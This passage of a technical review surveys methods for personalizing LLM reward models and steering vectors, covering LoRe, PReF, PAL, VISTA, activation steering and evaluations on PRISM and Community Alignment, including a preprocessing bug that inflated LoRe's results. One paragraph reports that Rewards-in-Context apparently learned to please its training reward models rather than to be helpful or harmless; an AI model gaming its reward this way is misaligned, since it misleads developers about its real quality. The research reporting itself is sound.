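Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, criticize LoRe and PReF for fitting each new person in isolation and for returning a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. They combine the factored reward with an encoder like VPL's. The encoder turns each of a person's choices into a bell curve, then combines the curves, giving clearer choices more influence. Each basis function also has a bell curve,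 and the functions with curves closest to the person's get the largest weights. A new person's weights can therefore be computed without any fitting, though they must again be non-negative and sum to one. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy than LoRe, PReF and VPL on three datasets, for both known and new users.

### More people or more answers from each

Barreto and colleagues call their basis functions reward features. Their model has the same form as PReF's, with signed weights, but they trained it without the decomposition. They replaced the last layer of a small language model, Gemma, with one output per feature and trained the whole network together with the weights of the raters, the people who supplied the comparisons.

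They also proved a result about generalization, meaning how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to the whole population, including people who supplied no data. Suppose m randomly drawn people each judge n pairs. For a given model, let ε be the largest likely difference between its average error on these data and its true average error in the population. On an error scale from 0 to 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

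$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

V_within measures how much the model's error varies between questions for the same person, and V_between measures how much its average error varies between people. Only V_within is divided by n, so collecting more answers from the same people cannot remove the uncertainty from sampling too few people. Adding people reduces both terms, and the limit shrinks towards zero.

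If δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.05 and V_between = 0.01, the limit is 0.048 with 100 people who answer ten questions each. Asking the same 100 people 1,000 questions each requires a hundred times as many answers but lowers the limit only to 0.042. Asking 1,000 people one question each lowers it to 0.022 with the original total of 1,000 answers.

For a fixed total number of answers, the formula therefore favors one answer per person. A factored model needs more than one, because a single answer reveals almost nothing about a person's weights. To apply the theorem to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model, which requires extra answers from each person. A second theorem covers the model that training selects, and its limit also grows with the variety of models training can choose from. If everyone has the same tastes, adding personal weights increases that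 variety without improving the best possible predictions, so a personalized model may need more data to do as well as a shared one.

The theorems apply to any reward model that takes the person into account, but they do not show that real preferences fit the factored form. In simulations, accuracy for new users rose when the number of raters grew from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts.

Another of their experiments shows why the training data must record who made each choice. They took an ordinary shared reward model and fitted personal weights to the 1,024 numbers that feed its last layer. After ten answers from each new user, the personalized model predicted 62.9% of choices correctly, compared with 62.6% for the unmodified model and 70.5% for reward features. A model trained on pooled choices apparently loses the information that distinguishes one person's taste from another's.

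### PAL: distance from an ideal answer

The brevity function above can represent a person who wants answers as brief as possible or as long as possible, but not one who likes medium-length answers best. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the ideal point model from psychology, which Clyde Coombs published in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in the space of possible answers, and an answer scores higher the closer it is to that point.

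PAL builds each ideal point from a small number of shared prototypes, and the person's preference vector contains the mixing proportions. Suppose one prototype is brief and neutral, at (2, 0), and the other is long and very warm, at (0, 2). Someone who mixes them equally has an ideal point at (1, 1), which means they would like an answer there best. The squared distance from this point is 2 to answer A and 1 to answer B, so this person picks A with probability 0.27.

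PAL is closer to the factored reward than it looks. For an ideal point a, minus the squared distance to an answer is

$$-\lVert \phi - a \rVert^2 = 2\,a \cdot \phi - \lVert \phi \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the answer's scores, and the middle term does not depend on the person. The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the program compares two answers. In PAL's simplest version, the reward is therefore a mixture of one basis function per prototype, with weights that satisfy LoRe's constraint. LoRe and PReF could also represent a preference for medium-length answers if training happened to find a function that scores it.

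Because the proportions are non-negative and sum to one, every ideal point must lie between the prototypes. With the two prototypes above, the model cannot represent someone who wants answers that are both brief and very warm, at (2, 2). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for new users whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes.

They also proved that, if enough people supply training data, the number of answers needed from each person grows roughly in proportion to the number of prototypes. Without prototypes, it would grow with the dimension of the space of answers, which is often in the thousands. Their upper bound on the error for a new user has one part that shrinks only with more training users and another that shrinks as the new user answers more questions.

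The main language test of PAL used summaries of Reddit posts and two simulated groups of users, a majority who always prefer the longer summary and a minority who always prefer the shorter one. A version of PAL whose ideal points change with the prompt predicted 93% of known users' choices and, after ten answers from each new user, 92% of new users' choices. A version of P-RLHF, which gives new users a generic vector, scored 91% on known users but only 55% on new ones. The comparison shows that fitting weights for new users helps, although a preference for long or short summaries is one of the easiest to learn.

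### How many weights to use

More basis functions can describe more kinds of taste, but each one adds a weight to estimate from the same few answers. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many functions, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater. Its functions are then of little use for predicting what anyone else wants.

| Method | Allowed weights | Weights per person | How the researchers chose the number |
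|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Non-negative, sum to one | Between 2 and 50 | Best accuracy on separate validation data |
| PReF | Any sign | 8 on Attributes, 6 on PRISM | Tested several sizes on PRISM and compared them with the strength of the patterns in the table |
| PAL | Non-negative, sum to one | 2 on the Reddit summaries | Validation data; the test had two groups |
| Reward features | Any sign | Mostly 32, also 128 | Compared a few preset sizes |

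PReF's decomposition could let developers estimate how many functions to use before training anything, because it measures how much of the table of choices each pattern explains. On the PRISM data, the patterns became much weaker after about the sixth. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained models with different numbers of functions and gave them 40 answers per user, accuracy also improved little beyond six. GPT-4o made the choices in this data from written profiles, so six may reflect how it imitates people more than how much people differ.

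Barreto and colleagues used far more features than the 13 properties that determined their simulated users' choices, and the extra features did little harm. With 32 or more features, accuracy hardly fell as the users' tastes became more diverse, and it kept rising slightly as new users answered more questions.

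## Turning the vector into behavior

A preference vector and a reward model can predict which of two answers a person would prefer, but developers still have to connect the vector to the language model that writes the answers. One way is to use the reward predicted for that person, either to choose among the model's outputs or to train a policy that takes the person's preferences as an input. Another is to change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

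### Choosing among the model's outputs

The simplest method leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, say 16, the reward model scores each one with the person's vector, and the person sees the answer with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling or reranking. With 16 answers, generating each reply takes about 16 times as much computation as usual.

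Reranking can only choose among answers the model writes. If 60% of people prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer concise ones, ordinary RLHF can produce a policy that writes detailed answers 98% of the time and concise ones 2% of the time. The chance that 16 attempts from this policy include at least one concise answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. Someone who wants brevity would get a detailed answer the other 72% of the time, even if the vector represented their preferences perfectly.

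Other methods act while the model is writing. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Reward-guided decoding, which *VISTA* lists as PReF's method, uses the person's reward to favor some continuations over others.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describe a related method, multi-objective decoding, which needs several complete language models. Developers first train one model for each objective, such as brevity or warmth. At each step, the program combines the models' probabilities for a token t, using the person's weights w_k as exponents:

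$$\pi(t) \propto \prod_{k} \pi_k(t)^{w_k}$$

Suppose the brevity model gives "Yes" a probability of 80% and "Well" 20%, while the warmth model gives "Yes" 20% and "Well" 80%. For a person with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, the mixture gives "Yes" a probability of 68%.

This rule follows from the kind of policy that RLHF aims for. When training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the best policy for a reward r_k is proportional to π_ref(y) e^{r_k(y)/β}. If the weights sum to one, multiplying these policies together with the weights as exponents gives

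$$\prod_k \pi_k(y)^{w_k} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\sum_k w_k r_k(y)/\beta}$$

This is the best policy for the person's weighted reward. The result is exact for complete answers but only approximate when the program mixes probabilities token by token. Every model also has to process every token, so three objectives triple the computation. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that overly severe constraints during decoding can make a model's text worse.

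### Asking for particular scores

Instead of running several models, developers can train one model to aim for whatever scores the prompt requests. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this because RLHF builds in values that users cannot change while using the model.

*HelpSteer* (2023) trains a prediction model on human ratings to score responses on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, then uses it to label a larger set of responses. The language model trains on each response together with its labels, which ran from 0 to 4. Afterwards, a user who wants a useful but short answer can request high helpfulness and low verbosity. Poor responses are also useful training data, because the model learns from them what low scores mean.

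This training only teaches the model to imitate labeled responses and does not check whether its own responses achieve the requested scores. *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges this weakness and introduces SteerLM 2.0 to correct it. The target comes from Bayes' rule, where a stands for the requested attributes:

$$P(y \mid x, a) \propto P(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, y)$$

The new model should be more likely to give a response if the original model would plausibly write it and the prediction model rates it as having the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the original model and trains the new one to favor those that match the request.

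A harder problem arises when few training examples have the requested combination of scores. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) added reward models' scores to the prompts in a dataset of assistant conversations. Most responses had middling scores on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and very few came close to the best achievable combinations. The model therefore had few examples from which to learn how to respond when a prompt requests high scores on both.

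Yang and colleagues had the model produce the missing examples. They asked it for the maximum score on every reward except one, with a random score on the remaining one, and collected 20,000 responses. They then discarded any response that scored below the 70th percentile on every reward and trained the model further on the rest. This training improved the trade-offs the model could achieve.

Yang and colleagues also had to decide which scores to request for a given set of weights. With two rewards, they requested the maximum score for any reward with a weight of at least 0.5. For a reward with a lower weight, they requested a score partway up its range, at a fraction equal to twice the weight. If someone gives harmlessness a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, the request is for the maximum harmlessness score and a helpfulness score 60% of the way up its range. In their tests, this rule beat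 using the weights directly as fractions of each range (70% and 30% here), which would mean requesting a worse answer than the model can give.

Their complete method took 153 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while training a separate policy for each of five sets of weights took 1,477. However, when Lee, Cho and Park later scored the method's responses with reward models it had not trained on, its performance collapsed. It had apparently learned more about what the reward models used in its training score highly than about what makes an answer helpful or harmless.

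A recent successor moves the conditioning into pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model while a separate encoder indicated which of 844 features, such as topics or styles, the next stretch of text would contain. For comparison, they took a similar-sized model with ordinary pretraining and trained it to follow a SteerLM-style list of the same features. On 100 test concepts, the encoder steered responses more strongly than the list did. Written instructions steered the comparison model more strongly than either method did, after training on the same conversations, but Castillo and colleagues say that the comparison favored the instructions.

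### Training directly on people's weights

Another group of methods puts the weights for several reward models in the prompt and uses reinforcement learning to raise the weighted sum of their scores. Unlike SteerLM, these methods penalize a policy that ignores the requested weights.

He and colleagues trained one policy on eleven weightings of two objectives, from 0/100 to 100/0 in steps of ten percentage points. They penalized average scores that strayed too far from the requested weights. They measured success partly by hypervolume, the area of score combinations that at least one of a method's weightings matches or beats, so a large value requires both good scores and a wide range of trade-offs. For humor and helpfulness, their policy's hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context. The gap was smaller for harmlessness and helpfulness, 10.2 versus 9.3.

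Raising the weight on an objective should always shift the responses further towards it. The policy from He et al. did this across all its settings, with a rank correlation of 1.00 for both pairs of objectives, while Rewards-in-Context reached 0.78 and 0.91. Their policy also handled weights it had not trained on, though these all fell between weights used in training. Reward models scored all the responses, so the experiments do not show whether people would notice or like the differences.

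The best choice of training weights depends on the objectives. Lee, Cho and Park found that training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but left a policy with almost no range for humor and helpfulness. Training mostly on extreme weights fixed the second case. Developers cannot know in advance which weights will be hard to learn, and those weights may change as the policy improves.

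Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the mix of weights during training. An opposing algorithm finds weights that currently produce low rewards and makes them more common, while the policy learns to handle them. Training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 20 for Rewards-in-Context and 102 for eleven separate policies, and MAESTRO's worst-case performance across weights was better than that of any other method in the comparison.

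One example from the paper shows how much the weights can change an answer. Someone asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy lists deer, ducks, elk and others. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

Factored rewards could supply the weights for such a policy if its objectives were the basis reward functions. LoRe's weights already have the right form, but PReF's can be negative, and these policies are not trained on negative weights. The prompts also name each objective, as in "80% harmless", while learned basis functions have no names. When Lee, Cho and Park removed the written descriptions of the objectives and left only the weights, the policy lost part of its range at the extremes.

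### Policies for an inferred vector

VPL's vectors have hundreds of unnamed entries, so a user could not specify one. Poddar and colleagues instead give the vector z directly to the policy. In their robot experiments, they started with recorded movements that had no rewards. They drew a random vector from the reference distribution p(z), used the reward model to score the movements as an imaginary person with that vector would, and trained the policy to do well by those scores. They repeated this with many random vectors so that one policy learned to serve people with different tastes.

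In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues trained a reward model but not a policy. Training a policy on random vectors from p(z) could be a problem here, because the UltraFeedback-P tests used no KL penalty to keep real users' vectors close to p(z). Those vectors might be quite unlike the random ones. Drawing the training vectors from the encoder's output for real users would avoid this mismatch.

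### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and later layers build on that list. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the output of one layer while the model generates text.

Researchers can find a steering vector for a character trait, called a persona vector, by comparing a model's activations with and without the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this method to 53 traits and credits it to earlier work, including *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Runjin Chen and colleagues.

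For altruism, a researcher instructs the model to be altruistic, has it answer a set of questions, then repeats the questions with the opposite instruction. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions and five versions of each instruction. The model may not follow the instructions, so *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) has another model rate how altruistic each response is from 0 to 100. It keeps only the pairs in which the altruistic version scores at least 50 and the other version less than 50. The program averages the activations over the tokens in each response and computes

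$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(P_i^{(\ell)} - N_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

S is the set of remaining pairs, and P and N are the average activations at layer ℓ for the responses with and without the trait. Subtracting removes much of what the two responses share, such as the question's topic.

To steer the model, the program replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where v is the persona vector and α sets the strength. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. The persona vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 would change activations of (1, 2) to (2, 1.5). A negative strength pushes the model away from the trait.

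*PERSONA* (2026) reports that traits became steadily stronger as steering strength increased. Some traits had little room to grow because the model already seemed highly dependable without steering. Self-interest barely increased even at high strengths, probably because it conflicts with the model's safety training.

Strong steering can damage the text. Castillo and colleagues tested difference vectors of this kind on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used another model to judge how strongly each response expressed the target concept, and measured quality by combining scores for fluency and following instructions. The vectors came close to the steering strength of Castillo and colleagues' own model only when quality had collapsed. Many studies avoid this problem by limiting the strength. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses strengths that keep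 the text coherent, so it measures only the effects of moderate steering. Fluency scores don't measure whether steering makes a model worse at mathematics or less accurate about facts.

A persona vector describes a trait of the model, not what a user wants. The warmth vector is the same for someone who loves warm answers and someone who finds them irritating, because the calculation uses no information about either of them. To personalize the model, developers must also decide which vector to add for each person and how strongly to add it.

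### From survey answers to a steering vector

*VISTA* computes a separate steering vector for each person from their preference vector. It uses survey answers instead of comparisons between chatbot responses, because people's values should carry over from one task to another. The main data come from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and cover 5,652 people in the United States and Britain. Each person answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and science. The researchers turned almost every question into a choice between two opposing statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and its negation.

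A VPL-style encoder with swap-guided training converts the statements a person chose into 32 numbers. Every training run with 32 numbers succeeded, but four of the six runs with 16 numbers and two of the six with 64 failed. The researchers attribute the failures to posterior collapse, which evidently can occur despite the penalty designed to prevent it.

A small network with 2.4 million parameters then turns the 32 numbers into a steering vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model Meta released in 2024. Researchers call such a network a hypernetwork because its output modifies another network. The program adds the steering vector at layer 10 for every token. During training, Llama answered survey questions as multiple choice, and the researchers compared its probabilities with each person's real answers. The training algorithm adjusted only the hypernetwork and left Llama unchanged.

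The resulting direction is whatever change makes Llama answer more like that person, and it does not have to match a trait that a researcher chose beforehand. All steering vectors have the same length, so they differ only in direction, and someone whose answers left the encoder very uncertain gets as strong a push as anyone else. The hypernetwork works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer who switches models has to train a new hypernetwork.

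### How much the person's vector adds

VISTA contains a reward model, called the value model, that scores possible survey answers for a given preference vector without using Llama. On the World Values Survey, it predicted 78.9% of held-out answers with the person's own vector, 70.2% with a stranger's, and 72.7% with a vector that represented nobody in particular. Because the person's own vector gave more accurate predictions than either alternative, the vectors are faithful for predicting survey answers. The gain over a stranger's vector was 8.7 points for VISTA, 6.6 for PAL and 6.3 for LoRe on the same survey.

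Much less of this shows up in Llama's behavior. The steered model predicted 64.9% of the answers correctly, only 2.3 points more than with a stranger's vector. The value model reached 72.7% without knowing anything about the person, so someone who only wanted to predict survey answers would do better to use the value model alone.

The researchers compared steering with the main alternative, which here meant listing the person's answers in the prompt. They also used two other datasets, PrimeX and Food2D. PrimeX has the opinions of 858 Americans on subjects such as medicine and risk. VISTA had to predict these from 18 answers about general beliefs, such as whether the world is a safe place, using the encoder trained on the World Values Survey. Food2D has simulated people whose taste in food depends on how spicy and how vegetarian a dish is. Their choices are random enough that even a program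 given their exact tastes would predict only about 66% of them.

| Held-out accuracy | World Values Survey | PrimeX | Food2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered with own vector | 64.87% | 63.26% | 61.44% |
| Steered with average vector | 63.31% | 60.85% | 50.40% |
| Steered with stranger's vector | 62.58% | 58.00% | 49.35% |
| Own answers in the prompt | 62.25% | 62.85% | 51.86% |
| Stranger's answers in the prompt | 60.44% | 60.21% | 49.35% |

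On the World Values Survey, steering was 2.6 points more accurate than prompting. But it still led by 2.1 points when both methods used a stranger's answers, so most of the lead did not come from information about the person. It probably arose because the hypernetwork was trained on thousands of other people's answers and learned what people tend to say. On questions that divided the population, the two methods were about equally accurate, and replacing the person's answers with a stranger's reduced the prompted model's accuracy more than the steered model's.

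Steering and prompting also performed almost equally on PrimeX. The gap between using a person's own vector and a stranger's was twice as large as the same gap for prompts, but this is partly because a stranger's vector did more harm than a stranger's prompt. Steering had a large advantage only with the simulated diners, whose histories consisted of comparisons between dishes. The prompted model did little better than chance there.

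Steering has a clearer advantage in compute, because it adds one vector to each request, while the prompted model has to process about 130 answers every time.

### Minority and majority answers

Personalization should help most when someone disagrees with the majority. On the World Values Survey, 27% of answers differed from the most common one. Using the person's own vector instead of the average vector raised *VISTA*'s accuracy on these answers by 6.4 points. It lowered accuracy on majority answers by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. *VISTA* also tested PAL's preference vectors in the same kind of steering network. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on minority answers and fell by 1.5 points on majority ones, for about the same overall gain.

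On PrimeX, VISTA gained 11.2 points on minority answers and lost 3.7 on majority answers. Listing the person's answers in the prompt gained 15.4 points and lost 7.8. Because majority answers are more common, VISTA's smaller loss on them gave it the larger net gain, 2.0 points compared with 1.1.

Even after these gains, VISTA predicted only 24.4% of the minority answers on PrimeX and 40.7% on the World Values Survey. When a person disagreed with most others, the steered model usually gave the majority's answer.

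*VISTA* also reports that on the World Values Survey, the prompted model did 3.5 points worse with a person's own answers than with a stranger's. This contradicts the 1.8-point improvement in the table above, which comes from the same people and questions, so the claim that steering is much better than prompting for minority views on that survey is unreliable.

### Stopping after a few questions

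Like PReF, *VISTA* can choose its questions one at a time, so that people need not answer all 130. Unlike PReF, it picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the person's answers to other questions. To estimate this, it draws 64 plausible vectors from the person's bell curves and checks how closely the predicted answer to each question is linked to the others. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to provide only a small fraction of the information that the first one did.

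On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after an average of 8 of 131 questions and kept 94% of the accuracy gain from a person's full set of answers. It achieved 44% of the gain after one question and 70% after two. A standard method from computerized testing, which places each person on a single scale, stopped after about 7 questions with 31% of the gain. Its best stopping threshold gave 42% of the gain, leaving it 1.65 percentage points less accurate than VISTA. These figures imply that the full set of answers improved accuracy by only about three points, so VISTA's improvement was also small.

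VISTA needed a larger share of the questions on the other datasets. On PrimeX, it stopped after a quarter of the available questions with 63% of the gain. On Food2D, it used 15 of 20 comparisons to get 96%, while the standard method needed only 10 to get 93% of its own full gain. Tastes in Food2D depend on only two numbers, which suits a simpler method.

### Writing in the person's voice

Writing an opinion is harder than choosing between fixed options, so for free text the hypernetwork produces 16 prefix tokens instead of a steering vector. The program inserts these tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than real words, ahead of the prompt. During training on PrimeX, the value model predicted which side a person would take, and the hypernetwork learned to make Llama write like someone else who had chosen that side. A second stage trained the hypernetwork on pairs of explanations that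 were similar in length but argued for opposite sides.

The researchers tested this on 686 new people. Another language model judged which side each text took, and the researchers compared that judgment with the person's survey answer. Personal prefixes were 1.2 points more accurate than the prefix for the average person. No other method had a statistically significant gain over its own version without personal information. *VISTA* beat unsteered Llama and every prompted version by 2.7 to 4.3 points, but a good part of that lead must come from things the average prefix already provides, such as a willingness to take sides. Personal prefixes again reduced accuracy on majority opinions, by 2.1 points.

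In 78% of the prompted texts, Llama restated the person's general beliefs, for example by writing that everything happens for a reason before discussing an unrelated policy. This happened in fewer than 1% of VISTA's texts. One person believed the government should not be responsible for retirement income. Unsteered Llama listed pros and cons, the prompted version argued for more government involvement, and VISTA wrote, "They have no business being involved in retirement income."

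The researchers drew that example from the 8.1% of minority opinions where the text took the person's side only with that person's own prefix. In another 5.7%, the personal prefix moved the text away from the person's view.

These tests cover only opinions on survey topics. *VISTA* acknowledges that people's stated values predict their behavior only modestly, so a vector that helps Llama state someone's opinion on retirement income may not help it advise that person on a real decision. *VISTA* also does not test whether steering weakens Llama's safety training.

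## Does the vector predict real people?

Preference vectors work well on simulated users with conflicting tastes, and *VISTA* found that they also help predict real people's survey answers. But most of the methods are designed to predict which chatbot answer a person will prefer. The evidence that they can do this for real people is much weaker and comes mainly from two datasets.

### Two datasets of real choices

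The 1,500 participants in PRISM first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. Each person then had up to six conversations with models from a pool of about 20. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the person's values or a controversial issue. Several models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

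Researchers turned these ratings into pairs in different ways. Lee and colleagues paired only the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each message, giving about 18 pairs per person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used every pair whose ratings differed by at least ten points, then removed questions that left little room for personal taste, for a median of 22 pairs per person. Bose and colleagues used fewer than four pairs per person.

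Even 22 pairs provide less information about a person than 22 independent pairs would, because many come from the same conversation. Participants also asked their own questions, so two people rarely judged the same answers. If one person prefers long answers about tax law and another prefers short answers about football, the data cannot show whether their tastes differ or whether the topics alone explain the difference.

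The second dataset, Community Alignment, comes from a study with 15,000 participants in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 people who had at least 50 usable pairs in the English-language data. The median person in this sample had 225 pairs, roughly ten times as many as PRISM's participants had.

### Separating shared taste from personal taste

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method from Eldagla and colleagues, measures how much a person's own weights add to a shared reward model. It splits the weights of a factored reward into two parts:

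$$r_u(x, y) = (\bar{w} + \delta_u) \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

The shared part w̄ is the same for everyone, and the personal part δ_u is how far person u differs from it. If the shared weight on brevity is 0.5 and someone's own weight is 0.8, their personal part for brevity is 0.3. Setting every personal part to zero turns the model into a shared reward model, so the change in held-out accuracy shows what the personal parts contributed.

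On Community Alignment, a person's own weights changed accuracy by −0.0007, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point and smaller than the variation between training runs (±0.0019). The shared part raised accuracy to about 67%, from 64% for the existing reward model that Eldagla and colleagues started from. On PRISM, the shared part also raised accuracy, from 59% to 63%, and a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a stranger's.

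Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths of the training penalty on the personal parts, including no penalty, and the personal parts never helped. An overly strong penalty is therefore probably not the reason. The personal parts also didn't help for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each, so a shortage of choices is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Personalization didn't improve predictions for new users either. Eldagla and colleagues trained the model on 140 people, froze the basis functions and the shared weights, and fitted only the personal part for 60 others. Using the shared weights for all 60, the model predicted 66.6% of their choices. Fitting a personal part to five of each person's pairs lowered this to 65.4%, probably because the fit reflected chance variation rather than taste. With 50 pairs, accuracy was 66.1%, still slightly lower than with the shared weights.

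These vectors are therefore not faithful. On both datasets, another person's vector predicts someone's choices about as well as their own.

### What the controls establish

A method may find no personal differences because it can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues checked for this by building differences into 60 simulated users. Each user's own weights outperformed another user's by 40 percentage points, averaged over four runs.

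For the second control, the researchers took the embeddings of real pairs of answers from PRISM and added an artificial preference, which pointed one way for half the users and the opposite way for the other half. With only 15 pairs per person, personal weights predicted 88% of choices and shared weights 57%. Without the artificial preference, personal weights scored 54%, about three points less than shared ones. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a strong and simple difference in taste, if one exists.

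Differences between real people may be weaker than the simulated ones. The smallest artificial preference in the reported results was half as large as the typical difference between two answers' embeddings, which makes it very easy to find. The simulated users were also unusually consistent, because the researchers left out pairs of answers between which a user would have been nearly indifferent.

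Both controls are also limited because they planted preferences directly in the embeddings, as a direction that a weighted sum can detect. The embeddings come from a reward model trained to judge answers for people in general, and that training may have discarded details that matter to only some of them. Barreto and colleagues ran into this problem in their simulations, where personal weights fitted to a shared reward model's internal numbers gained almost nothing. Reward Basis Decomposition uses people's identities when it learns its basis functions, but it cannot recover anything the embeddings leave out.

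An average near zero could also result from a few people benefiting and a few losing. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings represent differently. Their results are strong evidence against one common design on these two datasets, but much weaker evidence that people have no stable tastes in chatbot answers.

### The error in LoRe's code

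These results conflict with Bose and colleagues' report that LoRe consistently outperformed every other method they tested. Eldagla and colleagues traced the conflict to the code released with the LoRe paper. With that code's original preprocessing, LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices, which is implausibly high given how often even trained raters disagree.

The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the reward model with square brackets and quotation marks around them. The model could identify the preferred answer from this punctuation alone, and all the basis functions came to rely on it. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, the same as the existing reward model's. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because those turns had no rejected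 answer.

They also corrected a second mistake. LoRe's training can keep the basis functions close to the scoring layer of the existing reward model, but the code had loaded an unrelated layer instead. That unrelated layer was also the baseline LoRe was compared against.

The LoRe researchers told Eldagla and colleagues privately that the preprocessing error explains the difference in accuracy, so LoRe's reported lead on PRISM is not evidence of personalization. The error does not seem to affect the comparison by Lee and colleagues, in which LoRe scores 60% on PRISM. Testing each person's choices with a stranger's vector would have exposed the problem early. The stranger's vector would also have scored about 98%, because brackets identify the rejected answer regardless of whose vector the model uses.

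The corrected version of LoRe still did poorly on Community Alignment. It fitted 99.5% of the choices it trained on but predicted only 61% of new ones, three percentage points below the existing reward model. With a single basis function, which can't represent differences between people, it almost matched that model.

### PReF's study with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdocs at Harvard and MIT, mainly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the volunteer's weights, and the researchers used the other 15, drawn at random, to test those weights. The volunteers did not know about this split.

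Each test pair contained an answer from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and a personalized revision of it. To produce the revision, the program had GPT-4o rewrite the answer in many styles, such as formal or concise, and used the person's weights to select one version. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The basis functions came entirely from simulated users, so the result suggests that functions learned this way can be useful for real people.

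The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would produce, which means the volunteers differed considerably. Some chose the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits may not have included what the second group cared about.

The study compared a revised answer with an unrevised one, so volunteers may have preferred the revised answer because revision improved the text for everybody, or because most of them liked the same styles. A third answer, revised for a different volunteer, would have separated these effects from personal taste. The study is good evidence that people preferred PReF's answers to GPT-4o's default ones, but only weak evidence that each volunteer's own vector caused that preference.

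### Variational reward factorization

Lee and colleagues used three datasets to compare their method, variational reward factorization, with a shared reward model and four earlier personalized methods. One dataset, PersonalLLM, has simulated users. Ten existing reward models score eight answers to each prompt, and each simulated user combines the ten scores with different weights. The other two datasets, PRISM and a set of Reddit summaries judged by 40 paid raters, contain real people's choices.

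| Held-out accuracy, average of known and new users | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| Variational reward factorization | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

On PersonalLLM, all four earlier methods did worse than the shared model. PReF, which is not in the table, predicted 94.4% of known users' choices but only 81.1% of new users' choices, for an average of 87.7%. Each new user supplied nine pairs, which PReF could not select as it normally would.

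The shared model is hard to beat here because every pair compares the user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The ten reward models often rank two such answers in the same order, so most users make the same choice. A personal method can improve on the shared model only for pairs where users differ, but errors in its estimates of people's weights can lower its accuracy on every pair. The new method's 95.3% shows that a vector can overcome this problem, at least for simulated users whose tastes really are weighted sums.

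With real people, the new method's lead over the shared model shrank to 1.7 points on PRISM and 2 points on the summaries. The PRISM lead was still larger than the variation between training runs, about half a point. Increasing the base model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on PRISM by only 0.7 points and made training take more than five times as long.

It is unclear how much of the lead comes from personalization, because the method also changes how the reward model learns. When the basis functions that matter to a user conflict on a pair of responses, the training algorithm treats the prediction as uncertain and learns less from it. Lee and colleagues replaced this rule with the ordinary Bradley–Terry one, and accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared model, so the personal weights were not enough by themselves to produce the lead.

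Among new PRISM users, the method's lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was largest when only one of the person's choices was available. A single choice reveals very little about someone's taste, so much of this lead, too, probably came from better predictions about people in general. Replacing each person's vector with a stranger's would show whether it did, but the comparison does not include that test.

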